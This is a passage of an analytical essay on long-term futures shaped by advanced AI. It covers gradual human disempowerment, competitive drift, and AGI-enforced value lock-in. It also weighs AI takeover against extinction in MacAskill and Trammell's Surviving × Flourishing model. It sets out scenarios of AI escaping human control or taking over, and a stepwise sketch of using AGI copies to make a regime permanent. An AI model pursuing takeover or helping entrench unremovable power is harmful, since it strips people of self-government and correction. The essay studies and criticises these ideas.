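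People could lose their partial control without anyone building a caretaker. In their account of gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people reasonably well today. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The second, which they think may matter more, is that institutions can't run without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

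The process might start in the economy. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies supply what workers spend their wages on. If AI systems can do the work faster and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to companies that don't. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety laws for people but not for programs. Students stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which makes it more likely that machines will take them. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

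As less money flows to workers, companies have less reason to make what people want. People might live on shares or a basic income instead of wages, but owning wealth when rapid growth begins doesn't guarantee keeping power. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position before the industrial revolution but lost influence to entrepreneurs.

Culture has also depended on people. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities, which limited the harm they could do. AI systems could write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, so a harmful ideology might keep spreading however badly its human followers fared. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in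 the training data of later models. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because later models, even those from other companies, can easily slip into the same personality.

Governments have had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI profits and used machines as police would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law meant.

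Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to protect people from the others could easily backfire. If a government pays an income to everyone who has lost their job, it solves an economic problem, but its citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising for more automation. Even if each AI system followed its instructions correctly, people might end up like cattle on an industrial farm, housed and fed by a system they can't understand or change.

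The least certain step in the argument is that people who are no longer needed will lose influence. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them well because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that younger people still staff and pay for the country pensioners live in, and that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If so, the rights people establish while they are still needed could matter a great deal, though nobody knows whether those rights would last a thousand years.

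*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises accounts of gradual human disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. If a financial crisis or a public backlash stopped AI development for 30 years, people might have time to notice what they were losing and rebuild their institutions.

If everyone ended up comfortable, the case against gradual disempowerment would rest on the same arguments as the case against the caretaker, with two differences. Nobody would have designed the system to be kind, so there would be less reason to expect the comfort to last. There might also be no ruler, only markets and automated offices. It is doubtful whether Pettit's idea of domination covers that, but people would still have lost self-government.

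### A future that nobody chose

Assadi thinks people could lose control of the future to competition even if they kept every important job. He uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. For example, companies might copy the best-performing digital workers and modify them to concentrate harder or to fear failure more. After enough rounds, the workers' goals could be quite unlike their makers'. In space, settlers who used resources for art or comfort might lose out to those who used everything to expand further.

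Competition may be more likely to eliminate costly practices than modern life suggests. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, probably at some cost to their economies, and still prosper. But incomes are now far above subsistence, and technology has changed too quickly for any one set of practices to drive out all the others. If growth and invention eventually stop, competition would have much longer to do so.

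Assadi describes three ways to escape:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but have results nobody wants.
- Separate groups could agree on limits and enforce them together. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the scheme themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

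If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't offer figures of his own. If the three chances were 60%, 50% and 50%, the probability would be at least 15%. To get the product below 1%, someone would need to be quite confident that the escapes would succeed. For example, if each had an 80% chance of success, the product would be 0.8%.

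An unchosen future need not be bad, and Assadi leaves open how good it would be. If hunter-gatherers could have voted on farming, they might well have rejected it, and there would have been no cities, vaccines or universities. This is a problem for the view that the people affected should always decide. But something can win a competition without being good, so we can be glad of the results of farming without expecting to be as lucky again.

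### How a lock-in could work

Competition keeps the world changing, but AI could also stop it from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then competently pursue those goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A government that dominated the world and wanted to make its constitution permanent could:

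1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI control of the police and army, or design every police and military robot to obey the constitution;
3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time to check that the AGIs in charge still had the same goals.

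The last step would be as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

Death has usually limited how long a ruler's values last. MacAskill imagines Stalin escaping this limit by uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Future rulers might also design their citizens to like the regime, and then they wouldn't need to spy on anyone. Such a country would resemble the desired dystopias in Ord's classification. Its people would report being as content as those under the caretaker. They might even vote for the regime, but their votes would reflect how they were designed more than how good the regime was.

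A lock-in could happen without a dictator. If parents could choose their children's values, they might pass on the moral views of their time, and society would lose the fresh look that each new generation takes at those views. A democracy could also vote to make its constitution permanent. If that constitution lasted a million years, one generation would have chosen it for more than 30,000 later ones. Those generations would have as little say as a dictator's subjects, even if they had more rights.

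Rulers might not need all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether their rule becomes permanent depends on whether the rulers get better at keeping power. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, they have only a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years. If the risk of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

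MacAskill also points out that a future can be settled even if the people in power could change it. People who want elections are no better off under a dictator who could hold them but never will than under one who can't.

### Doubts about permanence

No political system has lasted more than a small part of human history, which might suggest that none ever will. MacAskill responds by comparing political change to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but still comes to rest. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will.

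His checking procedure is also less secure than it sounds. Madison could tell judges what he thought about a free press, but he would have no settled view on gene editing. The original AGI would have the same difficulty with anything people discovered after its training, and learning about the new world before answering might change its goals. Perfect copies of Stalin would have a different problem, because each would share his ambition and suspicion of rivals, but only one could be in charge.

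Even tiny risks add up over such long periods. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year would last a million years on average, which is only 0.1% of the roughly one billion years that the Earth will stay habitable. This wouldn't help the people living under the regime, but on the total view, what came afterwards could matter a thousand times as much.

Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, adds that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever. This matters most to people who care about distant galaxies, because a dictatorship that lasted until the aliens arrived would already have ruled for nearly all the time available on Earth.

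Extinction may also be less final than it seems. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If these replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction might be worth only about a quarter of what it would be if nothing replaced us.

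This changes the earlier example of Ana and Ben, who both scored extinction at 0 and a good democracy at 100. With a 75% chance of an equally good replacement, extinction would score 75. Ana, who scored permanent rule by a few at 80, would now see little difference between that and extinction, while Ben, who scored it at 0, would think it far worse than extinction. However, MacAskill's probabilities are guesses, and as far as we know, a civilisation has arisen on Earth only once.

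### Peace and freedom

Futures 5 and 6 are both peaceful and democratic, but peace and freedom are separate goals, because people can get peace in ways that take away their freedom. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state whose AI systems predict and prevent crime and unrest. Its citizens would be very safe, but they could no longer protest effectively or overthrow a bad government.

A world government could prevent wars between countries and might also stop the competition that Assadi worries about. But if it became a tyranny, nobody could flee abroad. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no rivals to keep up with, so they could let science and the economy stagnate, and they would see no evidence that people lived better elsewhere.

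Suppose that in a world of free countries there is a 0.1% chance each year of a war that kills a billion people, or an average of a million deaths a year. A world state with total surveillance cuts the chance to 0.01%, which saves an average of 900,000 lives a year, somewhat fewer than now die in road accidents. It also cuts the chance of such a war within a century from about 10% to 1%, and within a thousand years from 63% to under 10%. People could reasonably disagree about whether to choose the world state, depending on whether they care mainly about avoiding early deaths or about self-government.

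The calculation assumes that the state itself kills nobody. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, when the Soviet Union wasn't fighting a major war, so a criterion of peace that counts only wars would leave out those deaths.

The table below compares the six futures on three criteria. It assumes that the AI in future 3 and the rulers in future 4 have complete control and use it to prevent wars. The ranks are inferences from these arguments.

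| Reference future | Security of the peace | Self-government | Chance to correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction with nothing after | No wars, but nobody to live in peace | None | None |
| 2. Extinction with AI successors | Depends on the successors | None for humans | Depends on the successors |
| 3. Human survival under AI control | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd | Joint 3rd, since only the AI could |
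| 4. Permanent rule by a few | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd | Joint 3rd, since only the rulers could |
| 5. Democracy that stays as it is | 3rd or 4th | Joint 1st | 2nd |
| 6. Democracy that can change course | 3rd or 4th | Joint 1st | 1st |

The two democracies rank lower on peace because their citizens could stop choosing peace. Future 6 might be less secure than the other democracy because it is open to more kinds of change, or more secure because its people could respond better to a new threat.

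Treaties might provide secure peace with fewer sacrifices. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind all their military AI systems to a treaty if each could verify how the other's systems worked. Assadi discusses a similar idea, "treaty bots" that rivals build together, but he warns that one side might sabotage them. In 2015 a programming contest asked people to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear disarmament. The winning program looked harmless but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have pretended to dismantle bombs while keeping them.

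### Viatopia

All these criteria compare futures as if we already knew what a good society looked like. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed judging a society by where it is heading instead. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a viatopia as a halfway stage at which a society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will look like. A near-best future is one close in value to the best that people could feasibly reach. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can see that a good education will help.

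He contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians decide what an ideal society would be and aim for it. MacAskill objects that many of the utopias people have designed since Plato have horrified later generations. Piecemeal reformers, such as the philosopher Karl Popper, prefer to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy with them, but he thinks superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to set priorities. For instance, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer.

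MacAskill draws partly on the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and organise debates so that better arguments tend to win. One version is the "long reflection", which he and Toby Ord have promoted. People would first make the world safe and then take time to work out what would be best.

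Of the six futures, future 6 fits this description best. Future 5 is peaceful and free but fits poorly because its people's ideas hardly change. The caretaker doesn't fit because nobody can overrule it, but a temporary caretaker might if it kept the peace while people debated and then did what they decided. The case for viatopia differs from the ordinary case for democracy because it treats openness as a means of reaching a good future. People could therefore give up self-government for a while, or even permanently if they had found something better. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would object.

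MacAskill calls his list provisional, and some of it is less neutral than the comparison with Rawls suggests. Nearly everyone wants to avoid war, and almost as many want a low risk of catastrophe, although people who think humanity should die out might not. But many Amish communities limit their use of technology. And a believer who thinks God has already revealed how to live may see no benefit in encouraging her grandchildren to question it, and may feel that a society built around open debate has already taken the liberal side.

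Defenders could reply that a viatopia would let her and her neighbours live by their faith, as long as they don't force it on others. That reply works for the Amish, but not for someone whose faith requires everybody to obey it. Viatopia isn't neutral towards that person, and defending its liberal values would be more honest than presenting them as something everyone wants.

Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised more practical objections. One complained that MacAskill's "we" is ambiguous, because most people are unwilling or unable to hold this kind of discussion, and those who can don't agree. This reader thought that expecting a useful consensus was itself utopian. Others feared that there would be too little time or public will to discuss anything before companies made irreversible changes.

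Delay has drawbacks as well. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a 50-year pause for reflection might result in close to three billion preventable deaths. As with the delays that Bostrom considered, this loss could be relatively small on the total view but enormous on the person-affecting view. People could reduce the loss by using AI for medicine straight away and postponing only irreversible choices, such as who owns the stars. This would require AI that is capable enough to cure ageing but safe enough that people keep control of the big decisions.

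Openness is also hard to protect from competition. Suppose one country spends a century debating how to share out the galaxy while another launches spacecraft. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill thinks they might be, the second country could keep everything it reached. To prevent this, someone would need enough power to hold everybody back. Hanson similarly observes that MacAskill's earlier proposals would require a central power able to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. That power could be very hard to remove afterwards. MacAskill also wants a viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, which is already a limited lock-in.

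Another reader of the newsletter suggested that a society should never settle on a final answer, because a vision that seemed grand might turn out to be narrow. Keeping every option open forever would mean never acting on what people had learned. But a society could commit some resources to one vision and keep the rest in reserve.

The same reader wondered whether an aligned superintelligence would answer such questions better than humans. It might, and people could follow its advice in nearly every case while keeping the power to refuse. If the advice was good, they would lose very little by keeping that power. The danger, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state, is that the advice becomes too complicated for anyone to tell when to refuse it.

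## Models that multiply the chance of survival by the quality of the future

MacAskill wants people to aim for a viatopia, not just a safe world, because he thinks most futures in which humanity survives would still fall far short of the best ones. In August 2025, he and the economist Philip Trammell put this idea into a simple model in Forethought's *Supplement*. The model multiplies "Surviving", the chance that humanity gets through this century without an event that leaves the future worth about nothing, by "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if it does.

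### The two factors

The extinction of all Earth-originating life scores 0. A best feasible future scores 1, and it lies at the 99.99th percentile, so things would go better than that only one time in 10,000. Gambles give the numbers in between their meaning. A future is worth 0.3, for example, if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. The model is then:

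expected value ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

A fuller version would include a third factor, the chance of surviving later centuries after surviving this one. MacAskill and Trammell assume that nobody can change that chance now, so it shrinks the value of every option by the same proportion and doesn't affect which one is best.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) works through an example with numbers close to his own views. If Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, the expected value of the future is 0.08, where 1 is the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making Flourishing perfect would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival.

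The ratio of the two gains is:

[Surviving ÷ (1 − Surviving)] × [(1 − Flourishing) ÷ Flourishing]

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratio grows so fast because the gain from more safety shrinks as survival becomes more likely, while the gain from improving the future grows as its expected quality falls. Survival becomes the higher priority if we are pessimistic about it and optimistic about everything else. If Surviving were 0.5 and Flourishing 0.9, raising Surviving to 1 would add nine times as much value as raising Flourishing to 1.

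### Why scale isn't priority

The ratio of 36 compares solving one problem completely with solving the other completely. Nobody can do either, so a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. Suppose that $10 million could raise Surviving from 80% to 81% or Flourishing from 10% to 10.05%. The first would add 0.001 to the value of the future and the second only 0.0004, so the funder should spend the money on survival, even though the ratio favors Flourishing.

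MacAskill and Trammell therefore multiply scale by how neglected a problem is and how tractable it is (how much progress a given effort would make). They guess that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected. Survival is less neglected because most people already want to avoid being killed, while hardly anyone would pay to make sure that people put distant galaxies to good use. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all.

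But they also guess that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment for a pandemic without anyone's permission, whereas rights for AI systems or rules for settling space would need laws and perhaps treaties, and many people would oppose them out of self-interest. Some of these issues may not come up until AI has transformed the economy, and by then today's work on them could be out of date. MacAskill and Trammell reply that they once doubted anyone could make progress on AI safety, which now has dozens of organisations. They also think early decisions, such as who may mine asteroids, could set precedents for much larger ones.

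They suggest that neglect and tractability cancel out, which would leave the factor of 100 from scale. Yet they claim only that work on Flourishing is at least roughly as high a priority as work on survival. This caution is sensible because they are least sure about tractability. If Flourishing were 10,000 times less tractable instead of 100, its advantage would disappear.

### A narrow target

The argument depends most on Flourishing being low. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure in two essays. The first, *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), is about how hard it is to reach a near-best future if nobody deliberately aims at one. They call a future worth at least 0.9 a "eutopia" and one worth at least 0.5 "mostly great".

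Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, science advances safely, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would assume that such a world is close to the best possible. But if it were worth only a tenth as much as a best feasible future, an 11% chance of that future and an 89% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such a claim isn't intuitively obvious. They add that an outcome can be more valuable without anyone having the right to gamble on it.

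Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. A happy and wealthy society could make equally serious mistakes without noticing. It might own conscious AI systems as property, or give them votes and let them outnumber humans, and either could be a disaster according to some moral views. It might also fill space with the wrong kind of minds. Filling it with blissful minds that achieve nothing would be a terrible waste if achievement matters, as would filling it with hard-working achievers if only bliss matters.

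If the value of the future is the product of many factors rather than their sum, one big mistake could destroy most of that value. A society might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average of these scores is 0.78, but their product is about 0.02. Similarly, severe depression can spoil the life of someone with a good job, a loving family and perfect physical health.

A simple version of the model values a future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.64. If a future at that level counts as 1, the average future is worth about 5%, so Flourishing would be about 5%.

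This figure is sensitive to the assumptions. A society wise enough to treat AI systems well would probably also make wiser decisions about space, so the factors may not be independent. If all five scores always moved together, Flourishing would be about 17%. It would be far higher if serious mistakes were rare. Five factors that each score 0.9 give a product of 0.59, although 20 give only 0.12. The figure also depends on the benchmark. With independent factors, Flourishing would be about 11% if the 99th percentile counted as 1, even though the futures would be the same.

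### Which moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views would be satisfied by a wide range of futures. They call these views "easygoing" and the others "fussy".

The total view is fussy. It is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how valuable a future can be, and twice as many equally happy people are worth twice as much. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a wonderful civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Even filling every reachable galaxy would fall far short of the best future if people used them in ordinary good ways and the best ways were far better. As evidence that experiences differ this much in value, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their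 second most intense. This is weak evidence, because people aren't used to putting numbers on intensity, and an intense experience may not be a valuable one.

Unbounded views have implications that are hard to accept. On the total view, for example, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia on Earth. Many people would reject a view for that reason alone, and they might prefer a bounded view, on which extra happiness adds less and less until value reaches a limit.

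If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain an enormous number of other civilisations, humanity's contribution barely changes how close the total is to the limit. Doubling that contribution would therefore still roughly double the value humanity adds, so in practice the view is as fussy as an unbounded one.

If the limit applies only to humanity's contribution, a common-sense utopia could come close to it. But the view also needs a way to combine good things with bad ones, and there are two natural options:

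- It can count them separately, with a limit on how much the good things add. Suppose one star system of happiness is enough to get halfway to the limit, and one star system of misery is equally bad. A civilisation that spread to 10²² star systems would then fail to be mostly great if a single one of them were miserable.
- It can subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit afterwards. This view is easygoing, because a huge surplus of happiness makes up for a lot of misery.

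Under the easygoing option, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness elsewhere to balance them is worth nothing. Strangely, adding one happy star system would make that future mostly great. The option could also favour extinction, because if there is no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible one could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

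Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. But they consider only views that can rank any two futures and measure the gaps between them, and many people's values aren't like that. Someone might think that a common-sense utopia and a civilisation spread over a billion galaxies are so different that neither is better and they aren't equally good either, in which case they would have no value for Flourishing to put into the model.

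Suppose someone is unsure which view is right and gives equal weight to three, which value a common-sense utopia at 0.0001 (the unbounded view), 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia counts as mostly great. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think fairer methods of comparison would give the unbounded view more influence, because more is at stake in the best futures on that view.

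The choice of method can even reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a cautious plan gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. One way of comparing moral views makes the ambitious plan far worse than extinction, and another makes it clearly better than the cautious plan. People who agreed on every fact about the future could therefore still disagree about how large Flourishing is.

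### Whether people would aim at it

Hitting a narrow target can be likely if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The second essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), examines whether people would aim at a near-best future in the same way.

A surprising number of people who read drafts thought that nearly everyone would discover what is truly good and bring it about, once they had time to reflect and superintelligent AI to advise them. On this view, even a global dictator would probably do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. They argue that people now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these help with almost any goal. When everybody has plenty of them, someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about achievement will want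 quite different worlds.

Their main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them, just as many people believe they should give more to charity and don't. If there are no objective moral truths, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to end up with exactly the same values. Some commenters replied that even after long reflection they would still want people like themselves to get what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this confidence to that of a six-year-old who is sure a classmate will be their best friend forever.

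The dilemma is a good argument against expecting people to agree exactly, but they need to do so only if the target is as narrow as the first essay claims. On an easygoing view, they could disagree about a lot and still reach a mostly great future.

Growing wealth might make people more generous, since even greedy people eventually run out of things to buy. So far there is little sign of this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn them $800 billion a year. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income.

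Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. As in the earlier proposal for dividing up space, a majority that wanted a common-sense utopia could keep the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to a small minority that wanted as much happiness as possible. Groups could also share the same resources. If one valued only bliss and another only wisdom, they could create people who were both blissful and wise.

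Trade works less well between groups that want to use all the galaxies in incompatible ways. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. If people used 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats, the future would lose about two percentage points of its value on a view that weighs good and bad equally, but would be worse than extinction on a view that gives bad things 100 times as much weight. Future 4, permanent rule by a few, is a bad starting point for trade because the rulers may not include anyone with the right values.

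These arguments changed MacAskill's mind. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving civilisation at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. If Surviving is 0.8, the change from 1% to 10% reduces the ratio from 396 to 36, so the model's result can change more than tenfold when one author revises a philosophical judgement.

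### What readers objected to

MacAskill (2026) reposted the *Supplement* on the EA Forum in April 2026, during a week the site devoted to these essays. The forum's users have also voted on whether survival or quality matters more. One participant in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that because people have such varied ideas about life after AGI, we should expect that it could go in many ways and prepare for all of them. The reply was that uncertainty about what will happen doesn't mean that many things will happen. Someone unsure who will win an election doesn't conclude that all the candidates will share power.

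The reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the participant's practical point, since someone who is unsure who will win still has reason to prepare for each result. The model also leaves out how value is spread across possible futures, because flourishing is an average. A value of 0.1 could mean that every future is 10% as good as the best, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of perfection and otherwise a future worth nothing. In the first case, people should look for improvements that would help whatever happens. In the second, they should find out what separates the perfect futures from the worthless ones.

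The same participant felt that Forethought had a very specific vision of the future, which included an intelligence explosion and an early claim on resources in space. If that vision is wrong, people who follow it could spend years on rules for galaxies long before anyone is ready to settle them. This objection affects tractability more than the model itself, since a future without an intelligence explosion could still fall far short of its potential.

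A more common objection is that efforts to improve the distant future will "wash out" because later events will overwhelm them. Extinction seems to be the exception because it is permanent. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, replies partly by pointing to mechanisms for lock-in, such as AGI-enforced institutions. He expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely its possible values are spread) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

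His other reply is that the objection would also undermine work to prevent AI takeover. An AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build a civilisation of its own. Preventing this makes a long-term difference only if a human civilisation would be better than the AI's, which is a judgement about quality. Someone who thinks nobody can predict the quality of distant futures can't consistently make that judgement. The argument is persuasive, although it doesn't apply to people who want to prevent a takeover mainly because it would kill their families.

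### When takeover isn't worth zero

Grouping takeover with extinction as "not surviving" is odd if an AI civilisation could have some value. MacAskill's introduction gives extinction and permanent disempowerment as examples of failing to survive, but the formal definition in the *Supplement* counts an event as a failure to survive only if it practically guarantees a future whose value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The caretaker that governs a contented humanity in future 3 would disempower people permanently, but if its world were worth 0.05, humanity would count as having survived under this definition.

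Oddly, the definition also counts a peaceful democracy that could never leave Earth as a failure to survive, just like an empty planet, because on the total view such a democracy would be worth far less than 0.1% of the best feasible future. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that their definition counts some AI takeovers and human coups as survival and others as failures to survive, which they call unintuitive. They considered separating human-controlled futures from all others instead, but found that boundary too blurry.

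The figures in this example are invented and don't come from MacAskill or Trammell. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction with nothing after, a 15% chance of AI takeover and an 80% chance of ordinary survival, which is worth 0.1. The gain from turning every takeover into ordinary survival is 0.15 × (0.1 − the value of a takeover).

| Value of an AI takeover | Gain from turning every takeover into ordinary survival | Gain from turning every extinction into ordinary survival |
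|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.0075 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.005 |
| −0.5 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

Treating every outcome other than survival as worthless gives a combined gain of 0.02, which is correct only for the first row. If an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one, preventing takeover does not improve the long-term future. If takeover would be an s-risk worth −0.5, preventing it is worth 18 times as much as preventing extinction, partly because takeover is three times as likely.

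The second row also shows how the famous ratio can change even when the facts don't. If takeover counts as a failure to survive and has zero value, Surviving is 0.8, Flourishing is 0.1 and the ratio is 36. But a takeover worth 0.05 counts as survival under the formal definition. Surviving then rises to 0.95, Flourishing falls to about 0.092, and the ratio rises to about 187. Most of the increase comes from counting the prevention of takeover under Flourishing instead of Surviving.

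Giving takeover its own value also lets the model include a third kind of work, improving the future that would follow a takeover. If people couldn't prevent a takeover but could make it worth 0.05 instead of 0, they would gain 0.0075, half as much as from preventing every takeover. MacAskill and Trammell want developers to do such work by choosing AI systems' values partly so that a superintelligence would still produce a good future if it escaped human control. This is close to Christiano's search for good successors.

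The possibility of aliens complicates the comparison further. The model measures the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, and an unfeeling AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips would keep out any aliens who might otherwise have settled there. If those aliens would have created value of 0.05, the takeover would score −0.05, while extinction would still score 0 because the aliens could settle there. MacAskill and Trammell avoid the negative score by setting zero at a takeover by a worthless AI that spreads through space. Extinction then scores above zero, so the two outcomes still shouldn't be grouped together.

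### Risk that continues

David Thorstad, whose objections to Carlsmith's argument came up earlier, also argues that surviving this century matters less if the risk of extinction stays high, because humanity would then be likely to die out in a later century. People who say that the risk is very high may therefore be weakening their own case that preventing extinction is astronomically important.

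Suppose every century of civilisation is worth one point and the risk of extinction is 20% in each century, forever. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5 points in total, including this century's. If the risk is 1% per century, the total is 100 points. Reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05 points when the risk is 20% per century and one point when it is 1%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth one point in both cases, because the larger reduction in risk in the 20% case offsets the smaller expected future.

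This is a strong objection to the claim that surviving this century is worth billions of years of civilisation. It has less effect on the comparison between Surviving and Flourishing, because continuing risk reduces the value of both kinds of work. A civilisation likely to die out soon also has less time to enjoy any improvement in its quality. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, continuing risk is part of the third factor, which drops out of the comparison. They think dropping it favours Surviving, if anything, because efforts to lower risk in later centuries would probably look more like work on Flourishing.

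A related argument does affect the comparison. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and Flourishing of 1%. The average risk is therefore 20%, and average Flourishing is 10%. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to have done it in a badly run world, because most catastrophes happen there. The future they save has an average Flourishing of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the overall average. On the other side, MacAskill and Trammell mention that if running an advanced mind takes surprisingly little computing power, AI would be more dangerous, but the same resources could also support a much better future. They think this argument is weaker, though they accept that this is debatable.

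The usual answer to Thorstad is that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, risk is high now because people have invented dangerous technologies before learning to control them, and it will fall very low if they get through the next century or two. If the risk is 20% this century and next, and 0.01% per century after that, surviving this century is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10,000, or about 8,000 points, instead of five.

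The answer depends on the risk falling very far and staying low for thousands of centuries. If it fell only to 1%, surviving this century would be worth 81 points. Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid and from most pandemics, but a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Wiser governments might help, though each one would have to pass its wisdom on to the next.

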